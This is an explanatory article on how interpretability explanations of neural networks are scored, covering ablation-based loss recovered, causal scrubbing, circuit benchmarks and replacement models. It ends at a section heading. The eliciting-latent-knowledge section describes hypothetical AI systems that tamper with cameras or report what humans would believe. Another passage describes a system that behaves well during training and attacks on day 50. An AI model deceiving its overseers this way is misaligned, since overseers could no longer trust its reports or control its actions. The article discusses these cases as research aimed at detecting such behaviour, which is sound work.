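# Measuring how much of a neural network's behavior an explanation accounts for

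## Explaining a network's behavior and asking what it knows

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in terms a person can follow. An explanation in this field is a claim that certain parts of a network, working in a certain way, produce a certain behavior. Such a claim can be false, or true but badly incomplete, so researchers have proposed ways to score it. Some scores come from experiments in which researchers scramble whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant and measure how much of the network's performance remains. Other scores are based on the number of bits needed to write the explanation down, or the bits of surprise that remain once a reader has it.

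The scores also matter for working out what a model knows. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, have hoped to learn what a model knows by explaining its predictions. If every good explanation of those predictions has to include some fact about the world, that is a reason to say that the model knows the fact. This test depends heavily on what counts as a good explanation.

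### Networks, behaviors and surprise

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate numbers it computes for each input are called activations. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and its loss is its average surprise at the token that actually comes next.

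The surprise of an event with probability p is defined here as −log2(p) bits. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have a probability of 1 in 1,024, so their surprise is 10 bits. If we then learn that the coin has heads on both sides, the surprise of the run drops to 0 bits, although the two-headed coin itself now needs some explanation.

The other terms are easiest to explain with a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and two internal units, h = max(0, a + b − 1) and g = max(0, a − b). Its output is h + 0 × g. The unit h equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the network computes "a and b". The unit g equals 1 only when a is 1 and b is 0, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

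This network's average output depends on the input distribution, which is the stated collection of inputs and their frequencies. With the same weights, the average output is 1/4 if a and b are independent fair coin flips, but 1/2 if the two flips always agree. A behavior is a measurable property of the outputs over such a distribution. The average output is one behavior of this network. Another is its accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the right answer to "a and b", which is 100%.

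To find out what a behavior depends on, researchers use ablation, which means replacing an internal activation with something else and measuring the effect. Replacing g changes nothing. Fixing h at 0 lowers the average output from 1/4 to 0. A gentler variant, resampling ablation, gives h the value it takes on another input drawn from the distribution. With independent coin flips, the average output then stays at 1/4, because the resampled values occur with the same frequencies as the real ones. But accuracy falls to 62.5%, because the resampled value matches the right answer only when both are 1 (1/4 × 1/4) or both are 0 (3/4 × 3/4). The effect of ablating a unit therefore depends on which behavior is measured.

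### What a candidate explanation looks like

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for reverse engineering a network: breaking it into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing those hypotheses. Explanations differ a good deal in which parts they start from.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them, with a claim about what each one does. In the tiny network, the circuit runs from a and b through h to the output, and the claim is that h detects when both inputs are on. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses a circuit from a real image network, in which a neuron that detects curves feeds a later curve detector through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. People find this convincing only because they assume that no unnoticed "anti-curve" neuron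 cancels out the first one, which the circuit alone cannot rule out.

Another problem with circuits built from single neurons is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. A second kind of explanation therefore uses a learned dictionary of features instead of the network's own units. The method, sparse dictionary learning, looks for a long list of patterns such that adding a few of them together roughly reproduces the activations on any given input. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one thing, but they still have to find out what each one responds to and how it affects later parts of the network.

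The third kind of explanation is an estimate of the network's behavior derived from its weights, and it need not give anyone a feeling of understanding. ARC's version is the heuristic explanation, an argument for a best guess based on whatever structure someone has pointed out, with no other structure assumed. ARC's example is the share of zeros among the digits of π. Nobody has proved that it is one in ten, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, and a newly discovered pattern in the digits would change it. In the tiny network, treating a and b as unrelated similarly gives an estimate of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If someone points out that a and b always agree, the estimate becomes 1/2.

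ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* shows that this can work at a less trivial size. Its networks have four hidden layers of 256 units and random, untrained weights. ARC estimated their average output without running them, by passing an approximate probability distribution through the layers. In some cases the estimates were as accurate as those from running the network on many random inputs, and took less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method tracks only the simplest departures from a bell curve, and training can make more specific departures important. ARC has an idea of how to extend the method to trained networks but has not yet done so.

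### The vault, the cameras and the diamond

The question of what a network knows has a separate origin in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, and people watch through a camera. The system relies on a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for action sequences whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone.

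The predictor also predicts the footage correctly in those cases. The three authors argue that it could hardly do so unless its calculation included the tampering somewhere, and in that sense it seems to "know" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer.

One approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions about the scene, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. One translates the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms. The other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. As long as the people labeling the cases make no mistakes, both reporters give identical answers on all of them, so the training scores don't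 favor the first, honest reporter. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person, which is where someone needs the reporter's answer.

### The normal reason

In 2022 Paul Christiano, reporting joint work with Mark Xu, proposed examining why the predictor makes its predictions. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The predictions in these cases follow a specific pattern: millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and its appearance is stable over time.

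Christiano wants an account of how these weights, on these inputs, produce that pattern in the network's predictions. He sets aside the answer that training fitted the network to a world where diamonds stay put, because the weights alone determine what the network will do, whatever their history. Different predictors would need different accounts. One might represent lasting objects as a basic part of the world. Another might simulate photons bouncing off atoms, so that the diamond's permanence is a remote consequence of the physics.

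The account, whatever it is, describes the normal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. When the predictor again predicts that the diamond will appear on a new input, the proposal is to ask whether that reason still applies. Suppose a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same because the robber took care to match the original atoms, whereas normally it stays the same because those atoms stay where they are. Christiano thinks that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because they withstand small disturbances, but the robber caused an enormous disturbance and engineered it to leave no trace.

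All of this depends on what counts as an "explanation", and Christiano wrote that "we don't yet have an adequate notion" of one. His two candidates were ARC's heuristic arguments and the causal scrubbing method from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

The gap has not closed since. In 2025 ARC reoriented its work toward beating random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls a more concrete goal. Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he rests the program on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding them for neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. As an example, he says that anyone can generate math problems at random and measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody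 can derive that rate from how the model works. He still expects explanations to help define training objectives by the causes of a regularity, which is the idea behind the vault proposal. But he says ARC has spent little time on this lately because finding explanations at all looks like the bottleneck.

### A schema for "the model knows"

Christiano's proposal can be read as a definition of knowledge, roughly reconstructed below. He did not word it this way, and his immediate aim was the narrower one of flagging inputs on which the normal reason fails.

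> A model knows fact F if F appears in the explanations of behavior B, over distribution D and in language L, that score at least t on measure m.

| Symbol | What it stands for | A possible choice for the vault |
|---|---|---|
| F | the fact in question | the diamond is still in the vault |
| B | the behavior to explain | how often the predicted footage shows an undisturbed diamond |
| D | the inputs and their frequencies | cases without tampering |
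| L | the vocabulary of the explanation | lasting objects, or atoms and photons |
| m | the measure | the share of B that survives an ablation |
| t | the passing mark | 99% |

The weights determine none of these except, ideally, whether F appears. Someone has to choose the rest, and the choices matter. The choice of B mattered in the tiny network, where resampling h left one behavior intact and ruined another. The choice of D matters because, if nobody in the training cases tries to steal the diamond, an explanation of its appearances doesn't need to mention defenses against theft, even if the predictor understands those defenses very well.

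L is harder than it looks. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that tracks what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms like "inside the vault" or "out of the country". An explanation written in the predictor's terms would then not contain the sentence "the diamond is in the vault", though a simple function of those terms would give it. ARC named this mapping between a model's picture of the world and a human one as the core difficulty when it announced the 2021 report.

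The threshold for a sufficient explanation also needs a justification. ARC's own algorithm requires a partial explanation to cover all but a small fraction ε of the behavior, so the size of ε still has to be justified.

The phrase "the explanations" in the schema is also ambiguous. It could mean some explanation that passes, every explanation that passes, or only the best one. "Some" is very permissive, since an author can often add an irrelevant mention of F to a passing explanation without making it fail. "Every" is too strict, because a single passing explanation without F is enough to deny that the network has the knowledge. "Best" avoids both problems, provided there is a single best explanation and somebody can tell when they have found it.

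### What a measure might reward

People want at least three things from an explanation. It should match the network's outputs, be short, and identify the mechanism that actually produces those outputs. The measure m may reward only one of these.

Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network had learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. The researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A network that uses it to add perfectly on a twelve-hour clock could be described in three ways. A table of all 144 sums matches every output, but it is long and doesn't show how the network works. The rule "add, then subtract 12 if the total is more than 12" also matches every output and fits on one line,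 but it describes a procedure that the network doesn't follow. The account in terms of waves is harder to state, but it is the only one that describes how this network works.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the mechanism matters even when an explanation gets the outputs right, because an explanation that shows how causal structure produces a regularity also shows where to intervene to change it. The clock rule doesn't show which activations to alter.

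Daniel Filan and Mark Xu discussed a harsher example in a 2023 interview about ARC's work. A hypothetical AI system checks the date every morning, behaves well before day 50, and attacks from day 50 on. Training runs only to day 40. The explanation "It always behaves well" matches every output in training and is about as short as an explanation could be. But Xu's notion of a mechanism is close to an argument that makes it obvious why the system does what it does, and such an argument has to include that the date check came out the same way on every day of training. On day 50 the check comes out differently, so anyone who has this longer explanation can see, before the system acts, that the reason for its good behavior no longer holds.

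## Loss recovered: how much performance survives ablation

An explanation that credits certain parts of a network with a behavior implies that the other parts don't matter for it. Researchers can test this by ablating the other parts and measuring the loss again. If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly rise. Loss recovered expresses the result as a percentage:

> loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss under ablation) / (baseline loss − full network's loss)

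The baseline is the loss of a model that lacks the mechanism altogether, such as the same network with a whole layer switched off. A score of 0% means the ablated network does no better than the baseline, and 100% means it does as well as the full network.

Suppose a language model has an average loss of 3 bits per token, which rises to 3.5 bits when a researcher ablates everything outside the explanation. If the baseline is the model with a whole layer set to zero, and its loss is 13 bits, the explanation scores (13 − 3.5) / (13 − 3) = 95%. If the baseline is instead a simple predictor that uses only the preceding token, and its loss is 5 bits, the same explanation scores (5 − 3.5) / (5 − 3) = 75%. The ablation raises the loss by half a bit per token either way, so comparing two of these percentages requires knowing their baselines.

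### What the ablation puts in

The score also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. The tiny network that computes "a and b" for two independent coin flips again serves as an example. Its output is the unit h, which equals 1 on a quarter of the inputs and 0 on the rest. The loss is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, so the full network's loss is 0. The baseline shuffles the outputs among the inputs at random, which gives a loss of 0.375. Suppose someone claims that h is irrelevant, and three researchers ablate it in different ways.

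| Ablation | What replaces h | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | 0.25 | 33% |
| Mean | its average, 0.25, on every input | 0.1875 | 50% |
| Resampling | its value on another input: 1 a quarter of the time, otherwise 0 | 0.375 | 0% |

The claim is false, because the output depends entirely on h, yet it scores 50% under mean ablation. A constant 0.25 is the best guess without any information about the input, and its squared error is never very large. Resampling is harsher than removing information about the input, because it gives the network definite information about the wrong input.

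In a deep network, resampling has the further advantage of inserting only values that the network produces on some input, whereas the unit h never takes the value 0.25. Training fits the later layers to the activations that normally reach them, so an unusual value can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the missing information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for most activations and can push a model far from its normal operation, and finds mean and resampling ablation better in this respect. Even with resampling, values from different inputs may still form a combination that never occurs naturally.

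Zero ablation also removes information that is the same for every input, while mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies between inputs. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer (the standard architecture for language models) whose weights encode a known program that reports, at each position, what share of the characters so far are x's. The only useful information one connection carries is the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit has to include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but can leave it out under resampling, which replaces the information with an identical copy. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods, all based on resampling, against an answer key that assumed zero ablation, and none scored perfectly. When Miller and colleagues used the key for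 resampling and had every method work on individual connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

A fourth option is to set a component to the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reports that this finds smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. In the tiny network, that constant is the mean, but this isn't true in general.

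### Why 98% can be a poor score

Researchers often use loss recovered to judge sparse autoencoders, networks that learn feature dictionaries like those described earlier. They replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, run the rest of the model without whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, and measure the loss.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4's layers. Against a zero-ablation baseline, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with the autoencoder in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The percentage is so high because setting the activations to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

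In the earlier example, where the full model has a loss of 3 bits and the baseline 13, a loss of 3.2 bits scores 98% and a loss of 3.5 bits scores 95%. Suppose a model trained with a tenth of the computing power would have a loss of 3.2 bits, and one trained with a hundredth would have 3.5. The last two percentage points then represent a tenfold difference in training compute, and the last five a hundredfold difference. Most of the drop in loss from a ruined model to a good one takes little compute, because it comes from learning the most common patterns of text. Something similar seems to hold inside a trained model. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of the network, mostly in the early layers, is enough to reconstruct the head of the output distribution (the most probable next tokens).

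Restating the loss as training compute makes the shortfall easier to appreciate, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for comparable models, which outside researchers often don't know for a commercial system. The restated figure also still depends on the average loss. If a mechanism saves 5 bits on one token in a thousand, leaving it out of the explanation raises the average loss by 0.005 bits, which lowers the score in the example above by 0.05 percentage points. If the predictor in the vault story had a mechanism for recognizing camera tampering, and tampering were rare in the data, an explanation could omit that mechanism and still score above 99.9%.

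### Errors that cancel, and scores outside the range

The most studied circuit in language models is in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. It performs indirect object identification (IOI): given a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom handed a ball to", it predicts "Ann". Its discoverers measured the margin by which the model's raw score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one, then divided the circuit's average margin by the full model's and got 87%. This is loss recovered with the margin in place of the loss and a tie between the two names, a margin of zero, as the baseline.

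A circuit can match the full model on an average like this while differing from it on every prompt. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100%, but it recovers 75% of the margin on the first prompt and 300% on the second. Averaging these two percentages instead gives 187.5%, so the score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division.

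Miller and colleagues found both effects in the real IOI circuit. Taking the percentage for each prompt before averaging gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst cases too.

A score above 100% can also arise when the ablation removes something that was working against the behavior. If the loss in the earlier example fell from 3 to 2.8 bits, the explanation would score 102%, which would mean that it left out something that affects the behavior. If the loss instead rose to 14 bits, worse than the baseline, the score would be −10%.

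The 87% depended on several choices. The discoverers had ablated whole components outside the circuit by replacing them with averages, and had distinguished between positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the scores rose substantially. The scores fell when they used resampling instead of averages, or when the ablation ignored positions. Ablating individual connections at specific positions comes closest to what the discoverers claimed about the circuit, and the median score for that version was well over 100%. The scores also depended on the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

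Some of these choices have a right answer, since a claim about connections needs to be tested on connections. Others depend on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, the IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all if the other components are set to zero, but not if they are set to their averages over similar sentences. Two circuits found with different ablations may therefore explain different parts of the model's behavior.

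### Statistical tests of published circuits

A percentage doesn't show whether an arbitrary part of the network would have done as well. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits. Two are synthetic, from transformers whose weights encode a known program. The other four come from trained models: the IOI circuit, one that continues repeated patterns (induction), one that completes a range of years with a later year (greater-than), and one that predicts variable names in Python documentation (docstring).

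The three strictest tests work as follows:

- Equivalence: on a random example of the task, the circuit should beat the full model about as often as the full model beats the circuit.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing one from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

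| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both synthetic circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The synthetic circuits passed all the tests, which is some evidence that the tests are fair. But the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit outperforms the model, so a circuit that is slightly worse on every example fails, while one that is far better on half the examples and far worse on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the data didn't show a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

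The circuits did better in more lenient comparisons. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits, even random ones with 90% of the full model's connections. But about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed with little effect.

The results here also depended on the type of ablation. When Shi and colleagues patched in activations from altered prompts, ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

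### A common benchmark

A year later a large group of researchers tried to standardize the scoring. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a mechanistic interpretability benchmark, fixed the tasks, the models and the altered prompts that supply the resampled activations. Their faithfulness score subtracts a baseline, namely the model with every component ablated:

> faithfulness = (circuit's margin − fully ablated model's margin) / (full model's margin − fully ablated model's margin)

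This is the loss-recovered formula with margins in place of losses. Higher margins are better, unlike higher losses, so both differences change sign and the ratio means the same thing.

Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them, and plot faithfulness against size. The area under this curve is useful for finding the parts that help performance, while the area between the curve and 100% is useful for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt performance. If a method's circuits score 120% over half the range of sizes and 80% over the other half, the area under the curve is 1.0, which looks perfect, but the area between the curve and 100% is 0.2, where 0 is best.

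On the distance measure, the best method scored 0.02 for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and random circuits scored 0.75. The best method did worse on difficult school science questions in a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, where it scored 0.18 and random circuits scored 0.74. Circuits found by resampling from altered prompts did better than those found with mean or optimal ablation, as expected, because the benchmark also tests circuits with altered prompts. A competition later that year used the same benchmark, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

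The second part of the benchmark tests whether a feature corresponds to a particular step in a calculation, such as carrying the one in an addition. The test swaps the feature's value between two inputs and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw neurons, while a method trained to find the specific step did best. Good reconstruction of a model's activations therefore doesn't guarantee that the features match the concepts in a human explanation.

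### Replacement models

Since 2025, much of the work on larger models has replaced a whole class of components rather than single activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) did this in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. It replaced the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each position in the text separately, with a cross-layer transcoder. This is a dictionary of features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a given prompt, which traces how the features influence one another and the output.

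One way to score such a replacement model is to run it by itself and count how often its most probable next token matches the original's. According to a secondary source, Knowledge Atlas' notes on *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's largest transcoder matched on 50% of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model with another type of transcoder. The gap is hard to interpret because the second figure comes from a different model and a narrow set of prompts.

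To study a single prompt, researchers usually build a local replacement model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this model copies the original's attention patterns from that prompt and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. It can then match the original exactly. Loss recovered is useless here because the corrections would bring it to 100% however bad the features were. It is useful instead to measure how much the model's output depends on the corrections.

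Researchers use two scores for this. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels only through features, without passing through a correction. The completeness score is calculated one step at a time, as the share of influence arriving at the graph's nodes that comes from features, weighted by how much each node matters. If every path has two steps and features supply 80% of the influence at each, the completeness score is 80%, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, because it counts only influence that travels through features at both steps.

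*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on the same 100 prompts, and its own design came first, with a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902. The design with the second-best replacement score had the worst reconstruction. It used 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the top design, which gave the graph more paths for influence, so a higher score can come simply from a longer explanation.

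Neither score shows how well the replacement model would do without its corrections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, and separately tests whether the whole replacement model gives the same predictions as the original. Matching predictions matter because the replacement should explain the behavior on its own and respond to changes as the original does.

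*Circuit-Diff* (2026) altered a single fact in a language model and then analyzed the model with the old transcoder. On prompts about the altered fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about other facts, neither changed much. The paper interprets this to mean that the corrections absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent. Someone who looked only at completeness could easily miss that the features no longer accounted for the altered fact.

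Even a replacement model that needs no corrections could misrepresent the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a toy network whose logical steps are known in advance. The transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a sum of one-step shortcuts from the input, which produces the same outputs but gives a false account of how the network reaches them. The usual penalty for having many active features can encourage this, because skipping the intermediate steps uses fewer active features.

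### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they held everything outside it at its average value over the training data.

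The experiment required every circuit to reach a loss of 0.15 on its task, then compared circuit sizes. If the loss uses natural logarithms, 0.15 means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing a circuit while leaving everything else in place severely damaged performance on its task. Comparing sizes at equal loss avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but during the search the team rescaled and shifted each circuit's final outputs to improve its loss. This favors the circuits, and the team writes that they are unsure whether it is legitimate in general.

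Gao and colleagues got better evidence by using a circuit to predict a mistake on new inputs. The circuit, which closes nested lists, detects opening brackets and averages the result over the whole text so far. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close the list as if it were not nested. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The prediction would probably have failed if the circuit had merely happened to reach the target loss.

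Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the approach with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task. In this task, the sentence "when leo went to the woods," should continue with "is", and the same sentence with a girl's name should continue with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes gave the "right" answer more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10. No model would have learned the nonsense rule from stories, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

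In another experiment, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Drori ran the search 100 times on sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used a different rule, choosing the opposite gender to the second person, which always gives the same answer on those sentences. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but these circuits were almost always wrong. They had reached the target loss on one input distribution with a rule that the model wasn't using.

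Drori's searches used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects in hindsight that mean ablation would have given more faithful ones. The results are evidence against the search method, but they don't settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually.

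One reader of Drori's post suggested why such searches go wrong. Suppose two components outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to the right answer. Removing either one alone would change the output a lot, but removing both changes nothing, so a search that always removes everything outside the circuit can discard them together. The reader's remedy is to let an adversary ablate whichever combination of discarded components makes the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail. Gao and colleagues also regard mean ablation as an imperfect test of their circuits, and write that full confidence would require some variant of causal scrubbing, in which the hypothesis determines which activations may be resampled.

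## Causal scrubbing: testing a claimed mechanism

Ablating everything outside a circuit shows whether the circuit is enough for a task, but not what its parts compute. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues make this point about ablation in general in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Suppose someone claims that an attention head counts parentheses. If the head matters but does something else, a circuit that contains it can still score well on loss recovered.

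Causal scrubbing also tests the claim about counting. The method comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) and is based on the idea that activations with the same meaning should be interchangeable. If the head only counts, the network should do just as well when researchers replace the head's activation on one sequence with its activation on any other sequence that has the same count. The algorithm makes all such replacements at once and measures how much of the behavior remains.

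### What a hypothesis consists of

A computational graph is a diagram of a calculation, with a node for each step and arrows showing which results feed into which later steps. A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- G, a graph of the network's own calculation. Researchers may redraw it, for example by splitting a sum into separate terms, as long as it gives the same output as the network on every input in the data.
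- I, a simpler graph that is supposed to explain G. Its nodes are things a person can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
- A mapping that pairs each node of I with a node of G. Every arrow in I needs a matching arrow in G.

The mapping doesn't specify how an activation encodes its supposed meaning, so researchers can run the test without first working out the encoding. If a node of G has no counterpart in I, the hypothesis is that that node doesn't matter for the behavior. The behavior is usually the average loss, in which case G includes the loss calculation.

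Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and should answer yes if at least one of the first two is above 3. Its activations A, B and C all feed into D, which gives the answer. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, and D represents whether either is. Under this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.

### One run by hand

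The algorithm starts at the output and works back toward the inputs:

1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7). The right answer is yes, and the loss for this run will depend on how well the network's output matches it.
2. The output depends on D. Since the reference input has a number above 3 in one of the first two places, pick any other input that does too, say (8, 0, 4).
3. D depends on A and B. In (8, 0, 4) the first number is above 3 and the second is not. So for A, pick any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1). For B, pick any input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 6).
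4. C supposedly doesn't matter, so take its value on a completely random input, such as (0, 7, 2).
5. A supposedly depends only on the first number. Compute it from the 4 in (4, 9, 1), but take the other two numbers from another random input. Compute B in the same way from the 3 in (2, 3, 6).
6. Feed these values forward through the network and record the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, A comes out as yes, B as no and D as yes, which is the correct answer. B would have been yes on the reference input, but this change is harmless because D should be yes either way. Researchers repeat the procedure for many reference inputs and average the losses to get the scrubbed loss.

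An activation often feeds several later steps, and the algorithm then picks a separate input for each route through the graph, as though the network had a separate copy of the activation for each one. If several activations that supposedly don't matter feed the same node, however, the algorithm takes them all from the same random input. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives two reasons for sharing the input. Sampling each activation separately would make the result depend on how finely the researchers had divided up the graph, and it would destroy correlations that the network may need to work at all.

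A false hypothesis should raise the loss. Suppose the network always answers correctly, the three numbers are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and the hypothesis is that only A matters. When the first number is above 3, which happens 60% of the time, the answer stays right. Otherwise the answer depends on B, which now comes from a random input and matches the real B 52% of the time. The scrubbed network is therefore right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 80.8% of inputs. Shuffling the network's answers among the inputs would already give 73.1%, because most answers are yes. With errors as the loss, the fraction of loss recovered is only 29%.

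### Balanced parentheses

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. From earlier work, the researchers believed that it uses two tests. The count test checks for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The depth test reads from right to left and checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones.

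On random sequences the network's loss is 0.0003. Shuffling its outputs raises the loss to 4.30, which serves as the baseline. The researchers then tried a series of hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads do the count test and one head does the depth test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
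| The same, plus an account of where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| The 93% hypothesis, plus an account of how the depth head checks each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of the quantity it checks | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both detailed accounts together | 1.22 | 72% |

The improvement from 88% to 93% came from looking at the heads' outputs. The count heads pushed the answer toward "unbalanced" whenever a sequence began with a closing parenthesis, even if the counts were equal. The researchers noted that the 88% score alone would not have made this mistake obvious, because the simpler test and the real one agree on most sequences.

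Under the hypothesis, the count heads get their information from an earlier head that computes the share of opening parentheses. Allowing only swaps consistent with this claim gave 88%. But replacing the earlier head's output with its output on a random sequence still gave 84%, so this part of the hypothesis accounts for only about four percentage points.

The hypothesis about the depth head made the test much harder to pass. Under this hypothesis, the head checks each position separately, so the algorithm took the information at each position from a different sequence. A false sign of imbalance at any one of up to 40 positions can be enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". Testing the final hypothesis meant combining activations from as many as 51 inputs in a single run, and small inaccuracies added up.

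The final score of 72% also looks better than it is, because the baseline, made by shuffling the network's outputs, has a much higher loss than a constant prediction would. The network is very confident in its answers, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so always predicting a 26% chance of balance would give a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22, more than twice that, though its accuracy was still better, at 82% compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

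### Induction in a small language model

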